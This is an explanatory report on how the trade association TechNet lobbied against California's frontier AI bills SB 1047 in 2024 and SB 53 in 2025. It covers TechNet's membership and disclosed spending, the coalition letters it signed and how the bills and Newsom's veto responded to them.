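# TechNet's lobbying on California's frontier AI bills SB 1047 (2024) and SB 53 (2025)

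## TechNet, its members and its reported lobbying money

TechNet is a trade association that lobbies Congress and state legislatures for American technology companies, which pay it dues. In California it lobbied against SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, two bills on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Both bills set their threshold at 10^26 operations of training computation.

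Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in 2024 to make developers of frontier AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm and face legal action if they did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener's narrower 2025 bill, SB 53, aimed to make the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. It also aimed to protect employees who raise concerns. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

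TechNet's structure and several of its leading members are publicly documented, but its spending on the two bills is not, because California does not require lobbying organisations to report spending by bill.

### An association that lives on dues

TechNet dates from 1997. It is headquartered in Santa Clara and has an office in Sacramento, the state capital, and eight others around the country. TechNet's *Our Story* describes a membership ranging from startups to "the most iconic companies on the planet", with more than five million employees in total, in fields that include AI, finance, transportation, energy and the gig economy. In an undated announcement, TechNet gives the number of member companies as over 100. A bill on frontier models concerned most of them only indirectly, if at all, through the companies whose models they used.

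TechNet has two classes of member, only one of which can vote. An executive council serves as the board, choosing the officers, setting their pay and controlling the funds. These details come from TechNet's 2024 federal tax return, as presented in Siviq's *Technology Network*, a profile on a website that republishes nonprofit filings. TechNet took in $15.75 million in 2024, including $9.0 million in membership dues and $6.1 million in "supplemental dues", which together made up about 96% of its income. Its total income in 2020 was $4.3 million.

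Siviq lists $3.56 million in lobbying and political costs for TechNet. Members cannot deduct the share of their dues that covers these costs from their taxes. TechNet also spent $3.7 million on public relations, and the two amounts may overlap. Its five highest-paid contractors all had Washington addresses. Both figures are nationwide, and the return does not break down spending by capital, so neither can be used as an estimate of what TechNet spent in California.

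TechNet's members get lobbying staff without having to hire their own. According to TechNet's *Benefits of Membership*, its teams follow bills, brief companies on their status and who is involved, and argue the members' case to policymakers. Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) said companies usually join because, as they grow and run into legislation, they want a group that will support them and help fight bills they dislike. Membership also gives companies some cover, since TechNet can sign a letter against a bill without any member putting its own name to it. But a TechNet letter is not proof that a particular member agreed with it. TechNet's staff work out positions in consultation with members, and the public record does not include those discussions.

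Dylan Hoffman, TechNet's executive director for the Southwest, did most of its lobbying in Sacramento in 2024. *Tech Net*, an entry in CalMatters' database of the legislature, records that he testified for the association that July and August and that TechNet opposed SB 1047. Another lobbyist, Jason Schmelzer, also testified for TechNet that July. By September 2025, Robert Boykin was executive director for California and the Southwest. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025), an article on the news site Tech Policy Press, quotes him under that title.

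### Which AI developers were members, and when

TechNet announced on 24 January 2024 that OpenAI and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to model developers, had joined as members. Wiener introduced SB 1047 two weeks later. In the announcement, TechNet's chief executive, Linda Moore, said the new members strengthened the group's position in working with lawmakers on AI rules.

Anthropic was not yet a member when the coalition against SB 1047 sent its letters in March and May 2024. TechNet announced Anthropic's membership on 6 June, before the coalition asked Newsom for a veto in September. Moore's statement in the announcement was more general this time, about policies to help the country "win the next era of innovation". TechNet announced the membership of Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses, on 1 October 2024, two days after the veto, so Cohere was not a member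 during the campaign against SB 1047.

Google and Amazon appear to have been TechNet members from 2024 to June 2026, including 2025. Siviq's data lists Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, and David Zapolsky, who holds a similar post at Amazon, on the 2024 board. Both were also on the executive council that TechNet listed in June 2026. TechNet had changed its bylaws to open council seats to senior executives of voting members.

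OpenAI and Anthropic were probably still TechNet members in 2025, but the announcements that they had joined don't show whether they stayed. Confirming it would require a dated membership list for 2025. It is unclear whether Meta and Microsoft were members in either year. Neither had an executive on the 2024 board, but most member companies didn't, so this is weak evidence that they weren't members.

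### What California makes lobbying organisations disclose

An organisation that hires lobbyists to influence California policy is a "lobbyist employer" and must report its spending every quarter to the Secretary of State, who publishes the reports in an online database called Cal-Access. The reports are due about a month after the quarter ends, so the public doesn't learn what a group spent in August and September, during the last weeks of a legislative session, until the end of October. By then the governor has signed or vetoed the bills. Fines for late filing are not large. The state's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) fined one group, New Livable California, $2,764 for four overdue reports.

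A lobbyist employer report gives an organisation's total payments and lists the bills it lobbied on, but does not show how much went to each bill. According to CalMatters' (2025) analysis of the 2024 filings, California also does not require organisations to disclose which offices or staff members their lobbyists met, or which lobbyist worked on which bill.

A dispute over another bill illustrates the difficulty. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the 2025 session to fight AB 1064, her bill on children's use of AI chatbots. *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (Daily Journal, 2026) reported that Google and Meta had both listed AB 1064 in their lobbying disclosures and had spent much more in the second half of the year. This seemed to support her claim, but the article still found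 the numbers hard to verify "with much specificity".

TechNet's spending is even harder to attribute to individual bills, because it lobbies on so many subjects. According to CalMatters, Hoffman testified on at least eight bills on 2 July 2024 alone, on subjects including children's privacy, search warrants and government purchasing of automated systems. TechNet paid him about $247,000 that year in salary and other compensation. The filings don't show what share of his time went to SB 1047, and dividing a total evenly among the listed bills would be arbitrary, so no sum can be assigned to SB 1047 or to SB 53.

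Adding up every filer's lobbying reports to get an industry total counts some dollars twice. When a company pays a trade association to lobby, CalMatters explained, the company must report the payment and the association must report spending it. Other tallies leave money out. Capitol Weekly's *Second quarter spending on lobbying firms tops $89 million* drew on the separate reports of lobbying firms, which omit the wages of in-house lobbyists, so it would understate the spending of an association that relies on its own staff.

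### The sums on record

One California lobbying total for TechNet has been published, and it covers the first half of 2025. After a review of state disclosure filings, Lima-Strong reported in Tech Policy Press that TechNet had spent "nearly $200,000". A week later, the Tech Oversight Project's newsletter *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge* put the total at "~$200k". The group campaigns against the large technology companies, but the number is almost certainly not its own, because the newsletter gives the same figures as Lima-Strong for the same four organisations. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, funds both the Tech Oversight Project and Tech Policy Press, as Lima-Strong's article disclosed, but anyone can check the total against the public filings.

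That money paid for work on the two chatbot bills Lima-Strong was writing about and on what he called "numerous other tech and AI bills." The only published total ends on 30 June, before TechNet made its requests on SB 53 between July and September 2025. Lima-Strong expected the third quarter to be the peak.

Press accounts of California lobbying give no comparable total for the rest of 2025 or for any quarter of 2024, the year of TechNet's larger fight, when SB 1047 was introduced and vetoed. Those six quarterly figures, and the lists of bills that go with them, would have to come from TechNet's own reports on Cal-Access.

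TechNet's known lobbying spending is small by Sacramento standards. All organisations together spent a record $545 million on lobbying the state in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Energy, Tech Led Lobbying Spending of $545 Million in California* (2025). CalMatters put the total at roughly $540 million, using the same state data. At its early 2025 pace, TechNet would spend about $400,000 in a full year, less than 0.1% of the 2024 total. *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills* (Wu, 2025) counted at least $2.5 million in lobbying spending by technology companies in the first half of 2025, more than twelve times TechNet's amount.

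TechNet's lobbying looks more substantial, though, when compared with the AI developers' own. OpenAI did not lobby California officials until 2024, and its spending for all of 2025, as reported in Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*, was less than TechNet reported for six months. An association with an established Sacramento office added a good deal to what such a company could do alone. The table compares these amounts with Google's. The figure for Google's record quarter in 2024 comes from Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024).

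| Organisation | Period | Reported California lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | January to June 2025 | nearly $200,000 | Lima-Strong |
| Chamber of Progress (trade group) | January to June 2025 | nearly $200,000 | Lima-Strong |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | January to June 2025 | $60,000 | Lima-Strong |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | 2024 | nearly $7.4 million | CalMatters |
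| OpenAI | 2024 | nearly $140,000 | Piedmont Exedra |
| OpenAI | 2025 | more than $155,000 | Piedmont Exedra |
| Anthropic | 2025 | more than $200,000 | Piedmont Exedra |
| Google | July to September 2024 | $10.7 million | Bloomberg Government |
| Google | 2025 | more than $3.5 million | Piedmont Exedra |

Google's $10.7 million is the figure most easily misread. Google spent it in the months when SB 1047 passed the legislature and went to Newsom, and it exceeds the $6.2 million the company spent on California lobbying from 2005 through 2023. But Google was also fighting AB 886, a bill to make technology platforms pay news outlets. Senator Steve Glazer, quoted by the public radio station LAist, attributed the surge to the journalism bills, saying Google was spending to get a cheaper deal than the legislation would have imposed. Most of the money went through two other organisations, including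 $7 million to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group. That association's reported spending fell to $60,000 in the first half of 2025, which suggests how exceptional the payment was.

CalMatters named both AI regulation and the media bill as targets of Google's spending that quarter, so some of the $10.7 million may have gone toward defeating SB 1047. It is impossible to say how much, for the same reason as with TechNet. None of the money should be counted in a total for the SB 1047 campaign, or as TechNet's spending just because Google is a member.

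TechNet has federal and California political action committees (PACs) for campaign donations, which are separate from lobbying payments. The federal PAC raised $29,250 and spent $45,466 in the 2024 election cycle, according to ProPublica's *Technology Network (Technet) Federal Pac*. Transparency USA's *Technology Network (Technet) California PAC* lists the California PAC's donors and recipients without dates, so these contributions cannot be tied to the years of either bill.

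## The 2024 campaign against SB 1047, from first letter to veto

The clearest record of TechNet's objections to SB 1047 is the letters it joined as part of a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber's policy advocate, Ronak Daylami, signed them on behalf of the whole coalition. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), lists TechNet as an opponent but quotes only the coalition's letter and one from another trade group, Chamber of Progress. TechNet may also have written separately, and how much it spent against the bill is unknown.

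### What the bill required

The coalition first wrote about the version of 20 March 2024. It applied to "covered models", meaning those above the 10^26 threshold and others likely to perform about as well. Before training one, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination". That meant reasonably ruling out that the model had, or came close to having, a "hazardous capability". The bill listed several of these:

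- helping someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- helping someone do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- doing that much damage by acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human
- posing other threats of comparable severity

The developer had to certify its determination, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

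According to the Senate Judiciary Committee staff, a developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but only with safeguards, including cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut down the model and all its copies. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not train or release the model. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

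When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, a company running a large computing cluster would have had to verify the customer's identity and business purpose, keep records for seven years and be able to shut the cluster down in an emergency. The bill would also have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

The state Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. Courts could also order a developer to delete a model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

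The March version of the bill left audits largely to the developer's judgment. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which collects the bill's versions, analyses and votes, shows that an Assembly committee later amended the bill to require independent audits from 2028. Amendments in August changed the start date to 2026.

### Who signed, and when

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) posted the coalition's 26 March letter, which had eight signatories. The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) posted the 8 May letter, which had ten. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, a two-page appeal to legislators before the final votes, is dated 23 August in its file name. Its text names only the Chamber and "above organizations", so TechNet probably signed it, but this is unconfirmed. On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent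 Newsom a veto request with fourteen signatories.

| Date | Sent to | Signatories | Changes in membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Senate Judiciary Committee | TechNet, California Chamber of Commerce, Association of National Advertisers, California Manufacturers and Technology Association, Civil Justice Association of California, CCIA, Insights Association, SIIA | |
| 8 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | Ten, including TechNet | Joined: California Land Title Association, Silicon Valley Leadership Group |
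| 23 August | Legislators | California Chamber of Commerce and others | Unknown |
| 6 September | Governor Newsom | Fourteen, including TechNet | Joined since May: National Venture Capital Association, Los Angeles Area and San Diego Regional chambers of commerce, Tech San Diego, Technology Councils of North America, National Association of Women Business Owners (California). Absent: SIIA, California Manufacturers and Technology Association |

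The two associations missing in September were still on the legislature's list of opponents in October. At least one other joint letter also named TechNet, and Assembly Judiciary Committee staff quoted it in July.

The spring letters had little visible effect on votes. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill 9–0 a week after the first letter, and the full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. Resistance had grown by the end of August, when the Assembly passed the bill 48–16 and the Senate approved the amended version 30–9.

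### The "catch-22"

In the March letter, the coalition argued that the bill would put developers in a "perpetual catch-22". Developers have to train a model to test it, but the coalition said the bill would not let them start training until they had found the model safe. This, it argued, would stop companies from training frontier models altogether.

This misread the text. Senate Judiciary Committee staff pointed out that a developer only had to decide whether it could make a positive safety determination. The staff expected most developers to conclude that they could not, and then to train their models under the bill's safeguards.

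The coalition left the catch-22 out of its May letter. By then Wiener had replaced the determination with an optional "limited duty exemption". The coalition called this "a distinction without a difference" because the definition was much the same and developers without the exemption had the same duties as before. But those duties applied to developers that went ahead with training, so the coalition was now describing the bill much as the staff had.

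The Chamber raised the catch-22 again in a later letter, with more success. In June, staff of the Assembly's privacy committee quoted the letter and agreed that it was confusing to ask developers to assess a model that did not yet exist. Staff also thought it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill based on the idea that very large models are inherently risky. The committee removed the exemption, as the analysis on CalMatters explains, so developers could no longer use it to avoid the requirements, and every developer of a covered model had to assess its risks.

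### Liability for what others build

The coalition's complaint about downstream developers, who modify or build on another company's model, had more substance. In the March version of the bill, a capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on new data. The coalition wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. In August and September, it compared the bill to making engine designers liable for any dangerous product that someone later built around their engine.

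Wiener answered this kind of criticism in a public letter to two other opponents, the venture capital firm a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) quoted him as saying that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer failed to evaluate safety or take steps against catastrophic risk, "and if a catastrophe then occurs". This slightly understated developers' liability, because imminent threats to public safety could also make them liable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

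The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), was narrower than the March version. It required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Harm from a model combined with other software counted only if the model materially contributed to it. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties for it. The coalition nevertheless told Newsom that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability". The text does not support that claim, because reasonable care is a test of the developer's own conduct.

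Modifications below the fine-tuning threshold were a real problem, though, because the original developer still had to account for what others might do with its model, and the Assembly privacy staff doubted that this was possible. They cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, for the training of OpenAI's GPT-4. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens could start changing a model's behaviour. That is about one part in 65 million, while the bill set its threshold at almost a third of the computing power that defined a covered model. The coalition's example of a third party fine-tuning a model on data about weapons falls between these two levels. The committee responded by letting the state revise the threshold starting in 2027.

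Developers of open models had the most to fear. They publish a model's weights, the numerical values that training produces, so anyone can download and alter the model and the developer cannot recall the copies. The March version of the bill required developers to be able to shut down all copies and derivatives on all computers. The coalition was right that this was incompatible with open release. The June amendments limited the requirement to copies that the developer controlled, and the final text kept that limit. The veto request still listed "kill switches" among the reasons to reject the bill and did not mention the change.

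### Model size and the federal role

The coalition also objected to using a model's size as a measure of its danger. It called the definition of a covered model "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", arguing that a small model could be more dangerous than a large one and that responsible developers of large models would bear the costs.

Wiener defended the threshold of 10^26 operations by arguing that performance rises predictably with computing power. The largest models of the time had used about 10^25 operations, and safety tests on them had found warning signs, so he thought it prudent to test models that used ten times as much computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure.

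Senate Judiciary Committee staff agreed that part of the definition was unclear, because the bill did not establish who would choose the benchmarks for deciding whether a smaller model performed similarly. The final version dropped that test and required a training cost above $100 million. This made it easier to tell which models the bill covered and supported Wiener's claim that the vast majority of AI startups would have no new duties. The change did not address the objection that size is a poor proxy for risk. But the point that small models can be dangerous is a reason to regulate more models, which the coalition did not ask for. In August, the coalition said the definition should be based on capability but did not propose how to measure it.

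All four documents argue that frontier models are a matter for the federal government. In the spring the coalition cited Biden's executive order, which required developers of the riskiest models to notify the government and share safety test results. It also cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) work on testing guidelines, and in August it added a reference to draft guidance from NIST's AI Safety Institute.

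Wiener replied that joint action by the White House and Congress was in doubt. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that no congressional committee had passed a bill of SB 1047's scope. Goldman reported that Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety was connected to one of the bill's sponsors, noted that a future administration could rescind an executive order. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

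### Amendments, and a bill "broken at its core"

The August 2024 amendments addressed several objections the coalition had raised since March. Developers would send the Attorney General a statement of compliance instead of certifying compliance under penalty of perjury. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division but kept a Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations. They also required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Wiener said the changes took many of the industry's concerns into account, according to Fortune (2024).

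Anthropic, a TechNet member since June, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its possible harms, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting requirements. TechNet signed the veto request anyway. Google, another member, had registered in July as opposed unless amended, a softer position than TechNet's outright opposition.

In its August floor alert, the coalition acknowledged the changes on perjury and the timing of training, but said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill because it regulated the development of AI rather than its use. No amendment could meet that objection without turning SB 1047 into a different bill. Wiener answered that other bills before the legislature dealt with particular uses, such as deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination. Punishing a user after a mass-casualty attack would also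 come too late for the victims, which is a reason to put some duties on developers beforehand.

The coalition's remaining arguments about the wording were weaker. It asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not "totally eliminate" the possibility of critical harm. But reasonable care does not require eliminating all risk, and California law already held people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. The coalition also said that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns. A campaign would count only if its results were catastrophic, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

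Parts of the veto request were also out of date. It quoted a requirement for cluster operators to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, but the official summary of the final bill says "train". In May the coalition had warned that the bill would cost the state tens of millions of dollars, partly for the Frontier Model Division and CalCompute. State agencies' estimates for these two totaled $12.5 million to $17.5 million in the first year, so the warning was plausible over a few years. By September the Division had been removed from the bill and CalCompute was only a plan for a future cluster. The coalition still cited tens of millions of dollars, but now as lost tax revenue.

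### Opponents outside the coalition

Several other groups opposed the bill separately from TechNet. Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) is dated 11 March, two weeks before the coalition's first letter. Chamber of Progress dismissed the dangers as "speculative fiction", while the coalition said it shared the goal of safe development, although it told Newsom in September that the threats did not appear imminent. In August, Chamber of Progress and seven other groups called the harms "entirely theoretical" and asked for a veto in a letter posted by NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies. TechNet did not sign that letter, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed both it and the coalition's veto request.

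OpenAI (2024), also a TechNet member, sent Wiener its own letter on 21 August. It relied mainly on the federal argument, saying that agencies with national security expertise should handle risks such as biological and nuclear weapons, while states could deal with matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener's office pointed out in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that the company had not criticised a single provision of the bill.

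The National Venture Capital Association joined the coalition's veto request. The US Chamber of Commerce, which is separate from the California Chamber, did not sign any of the coalition letters that list their signatories.

Some of the most prominent opponents were Democrats in Congress. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber's news service, publicised a letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren, who thought the bill was skewed toward hypothetical risks and could harm open-source development. In both its August and September documents, the coalition quoted former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, who called the bill "well-intentioned" but ill-informed.

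### The veto message and the letters

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) to its threshold based on cost and computing power. He wrote that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. The coalition had made much the same argument in every document since March. He also criticised the bill for not considering whether a system was used in high-risk settings, which resembles the coalition's complaint that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications.

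Newsom disagreed with the coalition about the federal role. He rejected the view that California had no part in regulating the technology's national security implications. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to rest on evidence and science. He also wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols.

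Newsom's veto message does not mention downstream liability, open models, shutdown capability or customer checks, which took up much of the coalition's letter requesting the veto. The two share an objection about model size, but this is weak evidence of the coalition's influence because Y Combinator and others had raised it too. The coalition had told Newsom that California was home to 35 of the 50 leading AI companies, and he put the number at 32, which suggests that his office did not simply copy the letter.

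Senator Wiener's office responded that the veto left developers of extremely powerful AI with no binding restrictions from US policymakers. Wiener also noted that Newsom had faulted the bill for not going far enough. Extending the bill to smaller models to meet that criticism would have affected more companies, including some of the startups the coalition said it wanted to protect.

In its veto request, the coalition told Newsom it would support an executive order or "bill next year", perhaps one that built on the AI Safety Institute's new standards. This offer made it harder for the signatories to argue in 2025 that California should not legislate at all, though it did not commit them to any particular requirement. Newsom promised in his veto message to work with the legislature and outside experts on another approach. He then convened the Working Group, an expert panel on frontier AI policy,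 according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

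## What TechNet asked for in SB 53, July to September 2025

In the first half of 2025, SB 53 consisted mainly of a plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster carried over from SB 1047, and protections for employees of AI developers who reported serious risks. Wiener greatly expanded the bill after the Working Group published its report, and TechNet's requests concern that expanded version.

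### The Working Group's report and the July bill

Newsom released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025, and his office presented it as a guide to the responsible development of AI in the state (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). The report did not endorse any bill (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish information about their risks and safety practices and outsiders can check it. It also favoured whistleblower protections, independent evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents to the government. Companies were disclosing little at the time. A 2024 index gave major developers an average score of 31% for transparency about how they reduced risks.

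Wiener amended the bill on 8 July and announced the changes the next day in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The US Senate had recently voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. Wiener called the bill "a work in progress" and offered to refine it with all stakeholders.

The July version applied to "large developers", meaning anyone who had trained a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks) above the 10^26 threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, sets out what they had to do:

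- publish a safety and security protocol describing "in specific detail" how they tested for catastrophic risks, reduced them and secured their model weights
- publish a transparency report with each new model, including the results of risk assessments
- publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they used internally
- report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days
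- allow employees and contractors to report catastrophic risks or violations without retaliation

A risk counted as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The bill set no standard for how safe a model had to be. Unlike SB 1047, it did not forbid the release of dangerous models or require developers to be able to shut them down. It left the size of the penalties blank.

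### Opposition with conditions

TechNet registered as "oppose unless amended" on SB 53. In 2024 the coalition had told legislators that no amendment could fix SB 1047, so Wiener had little reason to change the text for it. This time the coalition gave him a list of changes and wrote that it expected amendments could address its concerns. A group with this position counts as an opponent until it is satisfied, and it does not promise its support afterwards. But it can bargain over the wording, and legislators know which changes would end its opposition.

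| Position | By 16 July | Added by 11 September |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose unless amended | TechNet, California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, Insights Association | |
| Oppose | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Business Software Alliance, Consumer Technology Association, Los Angeles County Business Federation |
| Support | Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action (the sponsors), and others | Anthropic, California Federation of Labor Unions, and others |

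The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had signed letters with TechNet in 2024, now took a harder position than TechNet and opposed the bill outright. The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members included TechNet members OpenAI and Cohere, did the same in a letter of 21 August. The Alliance argued that California should regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of foundation models, which had been the coalition's main argument in August 2024. In the passages that committee staff quoted from the coalition's 2025 letters, it accepted that a law could regulate frontier models and argued about which models the law should cover and how it should regulate them.

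Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). Anthropic wrote to the legislature that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Anthropic was probably still a TechNet member. If so, TechNet was asking for changes within days of one of its own members asking legislators to pass the bill.

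### The July letter

On 12 July, four days after the amendments, the coalition sent its first letter on the expanded bill. Committee staff quoted it at length but named only the California Chamber among the signatories. TechNet almost certainly signed the July letter too, because the letter it signed in September refers to "our July 12th letter".

Much of the July letter was about definitions. The coalition complained that "catastrophic risk", "dangerous capability" and "critical safety incident" overlapped, and that existing software could already "assist in a cyberattack". It asked Wiener to adopt the Working Group's test of marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines pose. Staff replied that a search engine can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can guide them through making one. That is a good answer on weapons,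 where the bill required "expert-level assistance", but a weaker one on cyberattacks, where the July text covered any assistance.

The coalition also objected to what it called the Attorney General's "unfettered" power to redefine "large developer" from 2027. Yet it complained that the Attorney General could not bring smaller developers under the bill without new legislation. It acknowledged the tension between responding quickly and leaving major decisions to the legislature, and suggested writing the bill with future national or international benchmarks in mind.

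The coalition compared publishing the detailed protocols to a bank posting its security camera plan and its guards' routines online. The comparison was unfair, since the bill let developers make any redactions necessary to protect their cybersecurity. The coalition also argued that a developer should not be tied to a published method when a better one becomes available, but the bill already let a developer change its protocol if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

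The letter's smaller requests included letting developers use their existing model cards (published descriptions of a model's abilities and limits) instead of a new transparency report. The coalition also wanted to limit the ban on misleading statements to intentional or reckless ones.

### Model risk or developer size

TechNet, the California Chamber and CCIA wrote again after further amendments on 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter in its analysis for a hearing on 11 September. By then, most of the bill's duties fell on "large frontier developers", defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The committee had introduced a $100 million revenue test in July to spare smaller startups. The California Legislature's analysis of the 2 September version, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), already gives the $500 million figure.

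The three associations first asked for the bill to focus on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They argued that small companies can build dangerous models, and quoted the Working Group's warning that tests based on the developer "may inadvertently ignore key players". They quoted it accurately but cut a sentence about Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which can look small by measures such as head count. They also left out a passage that supports the other side. The Working Group wrote that an exemption based on head count or revenue "may be appropriate" where the aim is to encourage startups, as the committee's was.

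In the quoted passage, the Working Group also warned that a size test could bring in huge companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. That concern does not apply to SB 53, which covered only companies that had trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Still, the associations were right that the report generally advised against ordinary measures of company size. In July the committee had cited the report's doubts about relying on computing power and responded by adding a measure of company size, which the report also advised against.

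A test based on risk would be harder to write. The Working Group called such tests promising but noted that nobody can evaluate a model's abilities until the model exists, while a developer can estimate computing power before training starts. It was also unclear whose evaluations the state should trust. The September letter did not propose a test.

The letter also overstated the gap in the bill by describing SB 53 as covering powerful models only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers still had to publish basic information about each model and report critical safety incidents, and the whistleblower protections applied to them. But they did not have to publish a safety framework or risk assessments, and the civil penalties applied only to large frontier developers.

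### Small developers in 2024 and 2025

The coalition objected in 2025 that SB 53 left small developers out, after warning in 2024 that SB 1047 would hurt small companies. In July 2025 it introduced this objection as "consistent with our position in SB 1047".

The two positions are consistent if the claim is that size does not measure risk. In that case, a size threshold burdens harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones. The coalition made this complaint about both bills in nearly the same words. A good test of capability would fix both problems, and most startups would still have no new duties because their models would not be dangerous.

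The two positions are harder to reconcile in practice. If paperwork and legal risk were too much for small companies in 2024, extending SB 53's full requirements to small frontier developers would impose some of the same burdens. The July letter itself warned against "stifling innovation in lower-resourced environments". Without a workable capability test, the coalition could object to any threshold for either including small companies or leaving them out.

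Commercial interest is another possible explanation. The July letter urged legislators to avoid "granting competitive advantages", and large developers have an obvious reason to want smaller rivals to follow the same rules. But Anthropic, itself a large developer, in its letter of support praised the exemptions for smaller companies. The coalition argued from the same principle in both years, but in neither year did it propose a way to cover dangerous small models without the burdens it had warned about.

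### Models that others modify

The associations also asked Wiener to make clear that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have "substantially modified". Otherwise, they argued, it would be unclear who was accountable, and innovation would suffer. They said the Working Group had recognised the different roles of original and downstream developers. The group did so in a footnote, where Bommasani and colleagues suggested that policymakers might want to give the two kinds of developer different obligations, and said that dealing with modified models was essential to proportionate regulation.

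The problem was smaller under SB 53 than under SB 1047, which imposed a duty of reasonable care. The bill penalised a large frontier developer for failing to publish or report what it required, making misleading statements or breaking the developer's own safety framework. The coalition had welcomed this change of focus in July. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excluded harm from a model combined with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the harm.

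The main uncertainty was which incidents a developer had to report. The bill covered incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models, but it was unclear whether this included incidents involving a copy that someone else had downloaded and retrained. The deadline ran from the day the developer discovered the incident, so it did not have to report incidents it did not know about. But a developer that read in the news about an incident involving a retrained copy could not be sure whether it had to file a report. The request to clarify this was probably the best supported of the September requests, and a sentence or two in the bill could have met it.

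### Trade secrets and internal use

SB 53 required large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The associations called quarterly reports unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the information. They said the Working Group "warns against this level of disclosure".

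The Working Group did not say that. The passage they quoted advises care in disclosing "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities" before telling those who can fix them. Under SB 53, companies would submit summaries, and only the state would receive them. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that companies could give the government sensitive commercial information "at little risk" if it had good information security.

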